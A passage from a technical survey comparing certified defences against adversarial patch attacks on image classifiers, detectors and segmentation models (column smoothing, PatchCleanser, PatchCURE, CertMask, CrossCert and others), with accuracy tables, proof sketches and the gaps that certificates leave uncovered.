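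The counts don't entirely fit that account. For cars, the most frequent runner-up was "cat" (34%), ahead of "truck" (24%). "Cat" or "dog" was the runner-up for almost half of all the images. The network may default to these two labels when a strip contains little information, much as a network that can't abstain assigns a digit to a blank band on MNIST. Huang's counts also add up to about half of the test set, twice the share that Levine and Feizi's results imply, so the model was probably weaker.

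Object size also matters. Huang shrank the CIFAR-10 pictures in steps from 32 pixels to 20, padded them back to 32, and retrained column smoothing and PatchGuard. The leads narrowed as the pictures shrank, and both defences' certified accuracy dropped sharply at 20 pixels.

For column smoothing, the number of columns that show part of the picture would explain why the drop came there. With 4-pixel columns, a picture 20 pixels wide appears in 23 of the 32 columns, and the other nine contain only padding. If those nine all vote for the same wrong class, the correct class can lead by at most 14 votes, short of the required 16. With a picture 22 pixels wide, it could still lead by 18.

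Huang takes this as evidence that recovering the label is inherently hard for small objects, and prefers to detect attacks instead. Shrinking a picture also removes detail, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. But the concern is reasonable, since objects in a street scene usually fill much less of the frame than those in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### Slack in the certificate

Zhou and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that PatchGuard certifies only 47.6% of the ImageNet images it classifies correctly. An image can lack a certificate and still be safe, so they overstate the risk when they describe the other 52.4% as open to attack.

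Checking each patch position separately is an easy way to remove part of the slack, and it gained BagCert 4 points on ImageNet. It would probably also remove a few points from the uncertified shares of Salman and colleagues' networks.

The rest, which is harder to measure, consists of images for which the votes alone allow a successful attack but no actual patch could change enough votes. When Metzen and Yatsura attacked their BagCert models, accuracy under attack closely followed clean accuracy across the models, but not certified accuracy. A designer who picks the receptive field with the highest certified accuracy may therefore give up some clean accuracy for a stronger certificate but little extra robustness in practice. However, the attack fixed one location and one target class in advance, and a stronger attack might change the ranking.

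### The methods compared

The table lists voting and score-map methods on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image, ordered by certified accuracy. The column width is b and the stride is s, which is 1 where none is given. Times are for 1,024 images. BagCert's clean accuracy comes from Chen and colleagues and is slightly higher than the 45.3% in *PatchCleanser*.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds | Source of the time |
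|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 3 | Salman and colleagues |
| Columns, original ResNet-50, b = 25 | 44.4% | 14.0% | 150 | Salman and colleagues |
| Columns, ResNet-50, b = 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 150 | Salman and colleagues |
| BagCert | 46.0% | 22.9% | about 9 | Metzen and Yatsura |
| Columns, ResNet-50, b = 25 | 64.7% | 24.7% | 69 | Chen and colleagues |
| PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 3 | Salman and colleagues |
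| Columns, Wide ResNet-101-2, b = 25 | 64.2% | 29.1% | 695 | Salman and colleagues |
| Columns, ViT-B, b = 37, s = 10 | 72.6% | 36.1% | 6 | Salman and colleagues |
| Columns, ResNeXt-101, b = 37 | 74.9% | 36.7% | 568 | Chen and colleagues |
| Columns, ViT-B, b = 19, s = 10 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3 | Salman and colleagues |
| Columns, ViT-B, b = 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 59 | Salman and colleagues |
| Columns, ViT-B, b = 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 32 | Salman and colleagues |
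| ECViT, ViT-B, b = 19 | 73.5% | 40.7% | 17 | Chen and colleagues |
| ECViT, ViT-B, b = 37 | 78.6% | 41.7% | 41 | Chen and colleagues |

ViP's large network scores higher still, with 74.1% clean and 45.4% certified accuracy. Clean and certified accuracy mostly rise together down the table, so the trade-off within one design is small compared with the differences between networks and training methods.

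The times are the least reliable column, and only those from the same study can be compared. Salman and colleagues used an A100 graphics card and excluded image loading time. Chen and colleagues used the older V100 and included preprocessing, yet their smoothed ResNet-50 took less than half as long. Levine and Feizi measured 2.5 GPU-seconds per image, or about 2,550 seconds for 1,024 images, which is 37 times Chen and colleagues' figure for the same type of network. PatchGuard's 3 seconds is the same as Clipped BagNet's, so it apparently omits the search for the window to delete. *PatchCleanser* reports 44 milliseconds per image for PatchGuard, which would be 45 seconds for the 1,024 images.

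Differences in image resolution cause little trouble for accuracy comparisons. The original column smoothing work used 299×299 images with 42×42 patches, and most later work uses 224×224 images with 32×32 patches. Both patches cover about 2% of the image. A 25-pixel column on the larger image is equivalent to a 19-pixel column on the smaller one, and the lead required for a certificate is 44% to 45% of the votes at both sizes.

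Training and tuning matter much more. Published certified accuracies for column smoothing with a ResNet-50 are 14.0%, 18.3%, 24.7% and about 27%, because the column widths, starting weights and training differ. This 13-point range is larger than most gaps between neighbouring methods in the table, and the certified accuracies of BagCert and PatchGuard fall within it.

The same problem affects later papers that reuse old baselines. Chen and colleagues list their own stronger rerun under the name of the original method, while Salman and colleagues list the original 14.0%. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues took their smoothing results from papers published in 2022. *CertMask* (2025) presents a defence that masks the image, and still compares it with derandomised smoothing, PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet. A large lead over "derandomised smoothing" in such a comparison may be due as much to the age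 of the baseline as to the new method.

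## Do defences that mask the image and classify it again do better?

Column voting hides most of the image and has the network classify what is left, whereas PatchCleanser hides only one or two small squares and classifies the rest. Against 32×32 patches on ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* reports 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy. ViP's largest model, the best of the column-voting defences, reaches 74.1% clean and 45.4% certified accuracy.

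### Two rounds of masks

The defence needs a set of square masks in which at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the patch is. If the patch is m pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, masks m + s − 1 pixels wide are large enough, because a patch that extends past the right edge of one mask must start at or after the left edge of the next. For 32×32 patches on a 224×224 image, PatchCleanser uses six mask positions along each axis, which gives a stride of 33 pixels and 36 masks of 64×64 pixels.

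The defence classifies an image in up to four steps:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. Take each mask that gave a different label, keep it in place, and classify the image again with every mask in the set added as a second one.
3. If all these two-mask predictions match the label that the mask gave by itself, return that label.
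4. If no minority label passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

An image gets a certificate if the network returns the correct label under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself.

The proof extends the argument behind ViP's detection method. Let M be a mask that covers the attacker's patch. The attacked and clean images are identical under M, and adding a second mask to both keeps them identical. The network therefore returns the true label for M alone and for M combined with any other mask. This rules out a wrong answer at every step:

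- The labels in step 1 cannot agree on a wrong class, because M gives the true one.
- A wrong minority label cannot pass step 3, because M is among the second masks and that pair gives the true label.
- Step 4 cannot return a wrong majority label. If the majority is wrong, the true label from M is in the minority, and it passes step 3.

The proof works for any classifier. The result is uncertain for images without a certificate, and *CrossCert* (2024) notes that PatchCleanser cannot guarantee a label from step 4.

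### Why double masking stays accurate

One 64×64 mask hides 8% of the image and PatchCleanser applies at most two at once, so the network always sees at least 84% of the image. A 19-pixel column shows only 8%. PatchCleanser lowered its transformer's clean accuracy by 0.9 points, from 84.8% to 83.9%, while column voting with 19-pixel columns lowered ViT-B's by 12.4 points. PatchCleanser also leaves fewer correctly classified images without a certificate, about 22% of the test set compared with 31% for column voting.

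PatchCleanser's certificate is stricter in one respect, because it requires a correct prediction under every pair of masks. The column vote can certify an image with about 73% of the votes for the correct class, even if the rest all go to a single rival. The stricter rule works because a good network usually recognises an object with a sixth of the picture missing.

The gain does not depend on transformers. With a ResNet, PatchCleanser had 81.6% clean accuracy and 53.0% certified accuracy, and the certified figure is higher than that of any column-voting transformer. Extra training data helped slightly. *PatchCURE* repeated the transformer experiment without the larger ImageNet-21k collection and measured 82.5% clean and 61.1% certified accuracy.

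### Computing time and patch size

If the masks in step 1 all give the same label, PatchCleanser needs 36 passes through the network. Each mask that gives a different label adds at most 35 more. For 36 masks, Saxena and colleagues count 666 different predictions, 36 with one mask and 630 with two. All of them must be correct for an image to be certified. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds on average to classify an ImageNet image, compared with 14 for BagCert and 4,740 for the original column smoothing.

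Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask must be larger. With four masks, each has to be 128 pixels wide, so two of them can hide 63% of the image. The time fell to 79 milliseconds and certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%, but clean accuracy was still 82.7%.

An attack can slow the defence down by making the masked predictions disagree, which triggers the second round. *PatchCleanser* therefore offers an alternative called challenger masking. When two masks give different labels, the defence applies both at once and discards any mask whose label differs from the new prediction. On a certified image, this never discards a mask that covers the patch, and it always discards a mask with a wrong label when the two are compared. The worst-case number of passes then grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. Certified accuracy stays the same, and clean accuracy is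 slightly lower.

A change in training can raise certified accuracy without adding passes. PatchCleanser trains its networks on images with two randomly placed squares hidden. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead hide squares where doing so causes nearly the most damage to the prediction. This raised certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% against patches covering 3% of an ImageNet image.

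Like PatchGuard, PatchCleanser needs a maximum patch size set in advance and gives no guarantee for larger patches. A higher maximum covers larger patches but lowers certified accuracy. Masks designed for 64×64 patches also cover every 32×32 patch, so their certified accuracy of 46.1% holds for both sizes. For 32×32 patches, this is still slightly above ViP's best result, even though the masks are designed for patches with four times the area.

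In *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) try to estimate the patch size from the image itself. Their method starts with masks covering a quarter of the image and shrinks them until no mask gives a consistent label. It assumes that any visible pixel of the patch can fool the network. An attacker could presumably make the outer part of a patch harmless during the search, which would make the estimate too small. The method therefore does not give the same guarantee as a fixed upper limit on patch size.

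### PatchCURE: masking inside the network

PatchCleanser runs the whole network for every mask, whereas PatchCURE runs the early layers once and repeats only the later ones. The early layers have small receptive fields, like BagNet, so a patch can affect only a limited block of the feature map, the grid of intermediate values they produce. Double masking then hides blocks of features instead of pixels, and the later layers, which have large receptive fields, classify each masked version. The same proof holds if some mask covers every feature the patch can affect.

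*PatchCURE* builds the front part from a ViT-B by restricting attention in the early layers to small groups of tiles. The groups are either full-height bands, 16 or 32 pixels wide, or 32×32 squares. The designer chooses how many of the ViT-B's 12 attention layers to restrict. If none are restricted, the defence is equivalent to PatchCleanser. If all 12 are restricted, the rear part only averages the features and applies a linear classifier, so repeating it for every mask takes almost no time.

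The table shows what happens as the split moves, using 32-pixel bands and 32×32 patches on ImageNet.

| Restricted layers | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| 10 | 79.8% | 46.2% | 77.2 |
| 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 |
| 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |

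An undefended ViT-B processed 191.7 images per second, so the fastest version adds almost no delay. Moving the split all the way to the start makes the defence almost ten times slower and raises clean and certified accuracy by about 4 points each. Most of the gain in certified accuracy comes from the first few layers.

The shape of the groups matters more for certified accuracy. A 32-pixel patch can touch two of the seven 32-pixel bands (29% of the image), three of the fourteen 16-pixel bands (21%) or four of the 49 squares (8%), and the masks have to hide at least that much. With no restricted layers, where the grouping only determines the shape of the masks, certified accuracy was 47.8% for the wide bands, 53.8% for the narrow ones and 61.6% for the squares. Smaller masks need more positions, so throughput fell from 19.7 images per second for the wide bands to 8.3 for the narrow ones and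 2.0 for the squares.

*PatchCURE* compares these versions with earlier defences on one graphics card. Where a defence has several settings, the table gives its most accurate or its fastest version.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, 16-pixel bands, 12 restricted layers | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
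| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCURE, squares, 12 restricted layers | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| Smoothed ViT, fastest | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 |
| PatchCleanser, fastest | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, 16-pixel bands, no restricted layers | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.25 |
| PatchCleanser, most accurate | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, squares, no restricted layers | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
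| Smoothed ViT, most accurate | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |

PatchCURE's certified accuracy is 21 to 24 points higher than that of PatchGuard and BagCert at about the same speed, partly because it uses better networks. When PatchCURE uses a BagNet-17, the same architecture as PatchGuard, it has 65.4% clean and 44.1% certified accuracy. But its BagNet-17 was trained with a newer procedure and reached 67.3% accuracy without any defence, compared with 56.5% for PatchGuard's. Double masking probably accounts for some of the 18-point gain in certified accuracy over PatchGuard, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

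The listed speeds are unfavourable to the smoothed transformers. Salman and colleagues' times imply about 17 images per second for the most accurate version, on hardware that ran an undefended ViT-B 5.6 times as fast as PatchCURE's. Adjusting for that difference gives about 3 images per second on PatchCURE's hardware, but the listed speed is 0.8. Even if every voting defence ran four times as fast as listed, PatchCURE would still have a version that was both faster and more accurate.

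### CertMask's single round

*CertMask*, from November 2025, reports much higher figures on ImageNet, with 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy against 2% patches. It uses one round of masks, arranged so that exactly six of them cover the patch wherever it is. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common class.

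The theorems in *CertMask* establish how many masks this coverage requires, but they do not prove that the decision rule returns the right label. Suppose the model predicts the correct label, "cat", under the six masks that cover the patch. The attacker may influence all the other predictions, and could leave one more at "cat", turn six into "dog" and the rest into "fox". "Dog" is then the only class that appears exactly six times, so the defence returns it. This can happen even if the model classifies the clean image correctly under every mask.

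The reported results look more like certified detection, which only requires the label to be correct under each mask on its own. CertMask uses 48-pixel masks for these patches, the same size used by ViP's detection method, which certified 74.6%. CertMask's reported accuracy against 3% patches rose from 74.0% to 78.6% when its masks covered each location once instead of six times. Checking every one-mask prediction would produce this pattern, since the network has fewer chances to make a mistake when there are fewer masks. Without a proof for the rule, the 75.5% should not be ranked against PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

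CertMask's speed advantage is also doubtful. Its number of passes grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But CertMask's masks are only 16 pixels wider than the patch, so it needs many more of them. Its formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for this setting, more than PatchCleanser's maximum of 666 predictions.

### When a mask hides the deciding detail

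Masking works well on photographs in which many parts of an object identify it, but it can fail when one small detail determines the class. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, one version of PatchCURE had 95.7% clean accuracy but only 33.8% certified accuracy.

In November 2026, Saxena and colleagues showed how severe this can be on German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. After ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of images with a small convolutional network and 4.8% with a ResNet-50. The small network misclassified about 3% of images when a mask was at the border, but 50% to 59% with one of the four central masks. It certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same with the digits hidden.

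Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the networks on images each covered by two of the defence's own masks. Half the time, they drew one of the two from the central 4×4 positions. They did not change the decision rule or the certificate, so the guarantee still holds.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy with the defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% |
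| Small network, mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% |

These gains of more than 50 points overstate the benefit over PatchCleanser as its designers use it. The designers hide two random squares in each training image, while the baseline networks here were trained without masks. Saxena and colleagues also trained each network only once and tested on 2,000 images. Still, the result shows that a mask-based certificate depends heavily on training.

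In an earlier study, column voting certified 30.1% of images from the same traffic sign dataset, also against patches covering 2.4% of the image. That is far more than PatchCleanser with ordinary training, but half as much as the mask-aware ResNet-50. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different networks and test sets.

### Which defence leads at each speed

For a system that must run as fast as an undefended ViT-B, PatchCURE with 16-pixel bands and all layers restricted is the best choice on ImageNet, with 76.3% clean and 47.1% certified accuracy. Slowing down to 20 to 60 images per second raises clean accuracy to 80% or more but hardly changes certified accuracy.

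PatchCleanser's fast version brings the next large gain, certifying 55.1% of images at about 12 images per second. It is faster than PatchCURE's narrow-band version with no restricted layers and certifies more images. Full double masking certifies 61% to 62% at 2 images per second. *CertMask* lists 82.4% clean and 64.9% certified accuracy for PatchCleanser trained with a version of Saha and colleagues' method. This is the strongest recovery result with a proof. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defence for images with several labels, also treats PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single labels.

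These rankings are for ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, PatchCURE with 32-pixel bands and six restricted layers certified 40.2%, about the same as the 40.7% that column voting reached in a 2025 study. PatchCURE's wide masks are a likely reason it did no better, and PatchCleanser's smaller masks might do better.

### What voting still offers

With column voting, the defender can reuse the same vote count to check any patch size, while a masking defence needs new masks and new predictions to cover a larger patch.

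Voting's most distinctive advantage is still that it can certify an image that already contains a patch. PatchCleanser cannot do this after a successful attack, because a mask that covers the patch changes the prediction back, so the masked predictions cannot all match the unmasked one. Zhou and colleagues' MRCert gets around this by using up to four masks at once. If the two-mask predictions do not all match the unmasked label, MRCert looks for a mask whose label stays the same under any two further masks. It certifies that label if the label also stays the same under any three further masks.

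The table gives their ImageNet results from October 2026. VOT is the column-voting defence from *CrossCert*. Round-trip accuracy is the share of images that the defence classifies correctly and for which it can also certify every patched version.

| Patch and defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16, VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16×16, PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
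| 16×16, MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32×32, VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32×32, PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32×32, MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert now beats voting on round-trip accuracy at both patch sizes and keeps clean accuracy 10 points higher. Voting has slightly higher ordinary certified accuracy against the larger patch. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images with 32×32 patches, their round-trip accuracy is almost equal (28.6% for voting and 28.2% for MRCert). MRCert is slow, taking 34 hours to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

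Both defences can certify a wrong label on an attacked image if they already misclassified the clean image. Zhou and colleagues consider this a particular danger for voting because its clean accuracy is lower.

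## What does a certificate leave uncovered?

The certificates described so far assume one patch that fits inside a square of known size, but a real attacker may use something else. For example, a certificate for a 5×5 square does not cover a strip 24 pixels long and 1 pixel high, which has fewer pixels than the square but does not fit inside it.

### Long, thin patches

In column smoothing, the number of votes a patch can change depends on its width but not its height. With 4-pixel columns on CIFAR-10, a horizontal strip 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel tall touches 24 + 3 = 27 of the 32 columns. The winning class would need a lead of 54 votes for certification, which is impossible with only 32 votes. If the same strip is upright, it touches 4 columns, and a lead of 8 votes is enough.

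The table compares three designs on rectangles of 24 pixels, using the formulas for the affected count. The required lead is twice the share shown, so a share above 50% rules out any certificate based on the count alone.

| Patch, width × height | 4-pixel columns | 12×12 blocks | BagCert, 7-pixel receptive fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×24 | 4 of 32 (13%) | 384 of 1,024 (38%) | 210 of 1,024 (21%) |
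| 4×6 | 7 (22%) | 255 (25%) | 120 (12%) |
| 6×4 | 9 (28%) | 255 (25%) | 120 (12%) |
| 12×2 | 15 (47%) | 299 (29%) | 144 (14%) |
| 24×1 | 27 (84%) | 384 (38%) | 210 (21%) |

Metzen and Yatsura measured certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for 24-pixel rectangular patches. The BagCert model that did best on square patches kept at least 40% at every aspect ratio, without retraining. Column smoothing fell close to 0% for the 24×1 and 12×2 patches. To certify a prediction against a 12×2 patch, column smoothing needs a lead of 30 votes, so a rival class can receive at most one.

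An actual attack with a 24×1 strip might still do little damage. The strip changes at most 4 of the 128 visible pixels in any one 4-pixel-wide column. The proof has to assume that this is enough to change the vote, but a real network's vote might often stay the same.

Larger images have the same problem. With Salman and colleagues' 19-pixel columns on ImageNet, a strip 94 pixels wide touches 112 of the 224 votes, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. If the strip is 1 pixel high, it covers 0.2% of the image, about a tenth the area of a 32×32 patch.

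Row smoothing has the opposite weakness, handling flat strips well and upright ones badly. MajorCert, which takes the majority label from separate row, column and block votes, could in principle cover both. A flat strip might overturn the column vote, but the row and block votes could still outvote it. But the block vote would need a lead of 75% against a 24×1 strip, so probably few images would qualify.

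### Several patches, or a larger one

N patches of width m can touch up to N(m + b − 1) column bands, where b is the band width. On CIFAR-10 with b = 4, two 5×5 patches can touch 16 of the 32 bands, so an image can be certified only if the vote is unanimous and every tie is broken in favour of the predicted class. With three such patches, no image can be certified.

An attacker can also gain by splitting one patch into pieces, because each piece touches b − 1 more columns than its width in pixels. With b = 4, a 5×5 patch touches 8 columns. Five strips, each 1 pixel wide and 5 pixels high, have the same total area but touch 20 columns if the attacker spaces them out.

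Masking defences need more masks to handle more patches. Zhou and colleagues explain that a defence like PatchCleanser, which checks combinations of two masks for one patch, must check combinations of four to recover the correct label when an image has two patches. With 36 masks, this raises the number of different predictions from 666 to 66,711, and four 64×64 masks can hide a third of an ImageNet picture. They outline a version of MRCert for N patches but leave its proof and implementation to future work.

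They also report that neither their column-voting baseline nor PatchCURE certified any 224×224 image against two patches of 48×48 pixels or larger. Voting with 19-pixel columns cannot certify these images because two 48-pixel patches can affect 132 of the 224 votes, more than half.

A single patch larger than expected is less of a problem for voting, because the defender can use the winning class's lead to work out how wide a patch each image withstands. Levine and Feizi describe certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as still high against 9×9 patches, for which certification requires a lead of 24 out of 32 votes. But the defender has to decide which patch size to require, and a real sticker's size in pixels depends on its distance from the camera. A sticker that is 32 pixels wide at ten metres is about 64 pixels wide at five. If the system crops each picture to the road sign before classifying it,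 a sticker on the sign takes up roughly the same share of the image at any distance. A defender who sets a limit such as "2% of the image" therefore has to make an assumption about how the system frames its pictures.

### Small changes to every pixel

An attacker who slightly changes every pixel affects all the columns, so the column vote offers no guarantee against this attack. Levine and Feizi worried that the method might even be unusually easy to fool this way, and tested it on 500 CIFAR-10 images. A vote is either 0 or 1 and has no useful gradient, so their attack used the network's class scores, averaged over all 32 columns. It adjusted the whole image in 50 small steps.

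Under this attack, column smoothing was less accurate than an undefended ResNet-18, but Levine and Feizi did not consider the difference dramatic. Column smoothing makes more mistakes even on clean images, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because the undefended network has no guarantee against such attacks either and a better attack on column smoothing's vote might widen the gap.

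They attacked the same model with 5×5 patches, using 80 random starts of 150 steps each. Column smoothing was much more accurate than the undefended network under this attack, and its accuracy stayed above the certified lower bound, as the proof requires.

Levine and Feizi also warn that a robustness guarantee does not ensure that the label is correct. Certified accuracy excludes images whose label is stable but wrong. A deployed system, however, cannot identify these images because it has no true labels.

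### Images that may already contain a patch

Researchers calculate certified accuracy on clean images, but a deployed system may receive an image that already contains an undetected patch. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) points out that a recovery certificate is still useful in this case. If the received image passes the 2Δ test, the model must give the clean original the same label, because removing the patch changes only pixels inside one m×m square.

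An attack can remove the certificate without changing the label. For ViT-B with 19-pixel columns, a 32×32 patch touches 50 of the 224 votes, so certification requires a lead of more than 100 votes. If the correct class leads by 150 on the clean image, a patch can reduce its lead to 50. The label is still correct, but the patched image is not certified.

The test is guaranteed to still pass after an attack only if the winning class leads by more than 4Δ votes on the clean image, which for ViT-B is more than 200 of the 224 votes. If all the other votes go to one rival, the winner needs at least 213 votes, compared with 163 for an ordinary certificate on the clean image.

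Certifying a received image that already contains the attacker's patch means allowing for one more patch, so the requirement is the same as for certifying the clean image against two patches. Yatsura and colleagues use this equivalence to estimate how often certificates survive an attack. A defender can't test every attacked version of an image, but can count the clean images that have a certificate against two patches.

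Zhou and colleagues' round-trip accuracy is the same measure. For column voting on ImageNet, it falls by more than half when the patch grows from 16×16 to 32×32. The required vote lead helps explain the drop. With 19-pixel columns, the lead on the clean image must exceed 136 votes for the smaller patch and 200 for the larger one.

Zhou and colleagues also tested MRCert and PatchCURE on attacked images. They placed one patch on each of 500 random images, using a method adapted from Levine and Feizi's. The table shows the ImageNet results. The last column covers only the images on which the patch fooled the undefended network.

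| Patch and defence | Correct label | Correct label with a certificate | Same, when the patch fooled the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16, PatchCURE | 67.6% | 12.8% | 0% |
| 16×16, MRCert | 62.4% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| 32×32, PatchCURE | 62.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 32×32, MRCert | 49.0% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

The undefended network was right on 14.6% of the images with the smaller patch and on none with the larger one. PatchCURE gave more correct answers than MRCert at both sizes, but it could not certify any of its correct answers against the larger patch. MRCert certified about half of its correct answers against that patch. A system that acts only on certified labels would need a fallback for three quarters of the images with the larger patch. Zhou and colleagues did not run column voting in this test, so it is unclear how many attacked images it would certify.

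### When no warning is not enough

Certified detection does not allow the same run-time check. Mask-based detectors such as ViP's warn only if a mask changes the predicted label. As Yatsura and colleagues point out, the guarantee depends on the predictions for both the clean image and the received one, and a deployed system does not have the clean image.

Suppose the network labels a clean photograph "cat" but predicts "dog" when one particular mask hides the cat's face. An attacker can place the patch where that mask will cover it and try to make the network predict "dog" for the unmasked image and under every other mask. If this works, all the predictions agree and the detector raises no warning, so the absence of a warning does not prove that the label is right.

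The usual detection certificate excludes clean images like this one, whose masked predictions disagree. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) introduces HiCert, which can certify some of them, including images that the network misclassifies. For example, suppose the network is only 40% confident in "dog" when the mask hides the cat's face. The mask also hides the patch, so the attacker cannot raise that confidence. A detector that also warns about masked predictions with less than 50% confidence would catch the attack, although it would raise more false alarms on clean images. The paper leaves images that keep their correct label after an attack to future work.

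False alarms matter because an attacker may want to trigger them. If every warning makes a car slow down or sends a traveller from a passport gate to a human officer, a patch can cause disruption without changing any label. *CrossCert* addresses this with unwavering certification, which guarantees that every patched version of an image keeps the right label and triggers no warning.

CrossCert runs two recovery defences, PatchCleanser and a column vote. It returns PatchCleanser's label and warns if the vote disagrees. In the basic version, there are three ways to get a guarantee:

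- **Both defences certify the same label.** No patch can change either answer, so the label stays the same and there is no warning.
- **Only PatchCleanser certifies the label.** The returned label cannot change, but a patch might change the vote and cause a false alarm.
- **Only the vote certifies the label, and PatchCleanser agrees on the clean image.** A patch might change PatchCleanser's answer, but the vote would then disagree and raise a warning.

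The full version can certify detection even when neither defence certifies the image on its own. It lists the wrong labels that each defence might return for each patch location, and certifies detection if no location allows both to return the same wrong label. For example, if a patch could make PatchCleanser return "dog" only at one location and make the vote return "dog" only at another, a single patch could not make both return "dog". This check raised certified detection on ImageNet from 61.1% to 63.2% against patches covering 2% of the image.

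CrossCert also had to change PatchCleanser. The original second round tests only minority labels, so an attacked image can get the right label from the final majority vote, which has no guarantee. CrossCert tests every mask in the second round, so a certified image never reaches the majority vote, and CrossCert can warn about any label that comes from it.

The table gives the share of ImageNet images that CrossCert classifies correctly and certifies in each sense.

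| Patch size | Detection | Recovery | Right label and no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pixels | 67.8% | 61.9% | 44.7% |
| 2% | 63.2% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| 3% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 35.5% |

ViP's detector certified 74.0% of images at the 2% patch size in the same experiments, but it does not protect against deliberate false alarms. CrossCert's strongest guarantee requires both of its defences to certify the image, so it cannot cover more images than the column vote does. Improving PatchCleanser alone could therefore raise coverage only to that limit.

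### Finding objects

A car that has to locate pedestrians needs more than a label for the whole picture. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, and an attacker may use a patch to make a box disappear.

DetectorGuard checks for missing boxes in an object detector's output. It computes local scores with small receptive fields, clips them so that no single score can dominate, and adds them up in a sliding window to map where objects are likely to be. It then compares this map with the boxes from an ordinary detector and raises an alert if the map shows strong evidence of an object where there is no box. If an object is certified, a patch cannot hide it without causing an alert.

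DetectorGuard's guarantee covers only attacks that hide objects, not attacks that make the detector draw boxes around objects that do not exist. On clean images, DetectorGuard performed within 1% of the ordinary detector, because it returns that detector's boxes whenever it finds nothing suspicious.

### Labelling every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "road" or "building", to each pixel. Column smoothing does not transfer well to this task, because a network that sees only a narrow strip would have to guess the class of every hidden pixel. Yatsura and colleagues' method, demasked smoothing, spreads the visible parts across the image and fills in the rest:

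1. Divide the image into vertical bands as wide as the patch.
2. Make five masked copies, with every fifth band visible in each, so that each band is visible in exactly one copy.
3. Use an inpainting model, which reconstructs missing parts of pictures, to fill in the hidden bands.
4. Run an ordinary segmentation network on each completed picture, and give every pixel the class that most of the five results assign to it.

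A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring bands, so it can affect at most two of the five results. If all five agree on a pixel, at least three still agree after an attack, so the pixel's class cannot change. In general, if one patch can affect at most T of K copies, a unanimous vote is safe if K is at least 2T + 1. Against N patches, K must be at least 2NT + 1, so two patches would require nine copies.

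Yatsura and colleagues tested the method on ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes. Against patches covering 0.5% of the image, an average of 46% of each image's pixels were both correct and certified. On clean images, the defence more than halved the network's mean intersection over union, from 53.1% to 24.9%. This measure compares the predicted and true regions for each class and equals 100% for a perfect result.

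The detection method hides one band of the image at a time and flags any pixel whose class changes. Against patches covering 1% of the image, it certified 63% of pixels and left the original segmentation unchanged, but it raised false alerts on 20% of correctly classified pixels in clean images.

The share of certified pixels can be misleading on its own. When Yatsura and colleagues applied narrow columns directly to an ordinary segmentation network, without filling in the hidden parts, it certified 28% of pixels correctly on 200 images, but its mean intersection over union was only 0.4%. The network misclassified the black areas as wall, so the vote usually labelled the entire picture "wall", a common class in ADE20K.

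A more basic limit is that a patch can completely cover a small object. No defence can then recover the object's pixels, and neither could a person looking at the picture. The same limit applies to a classifier whose answer depends on an object that the patch can hide.

### Several labels at once

Some classifiers have to list every object in an image, such as a bus, a dog and a bicycle in a street photograph. PatchDEMUX (2025) treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies a single-label defence, such as PatchCleanser, to each one, so every answer can have its own certificate.

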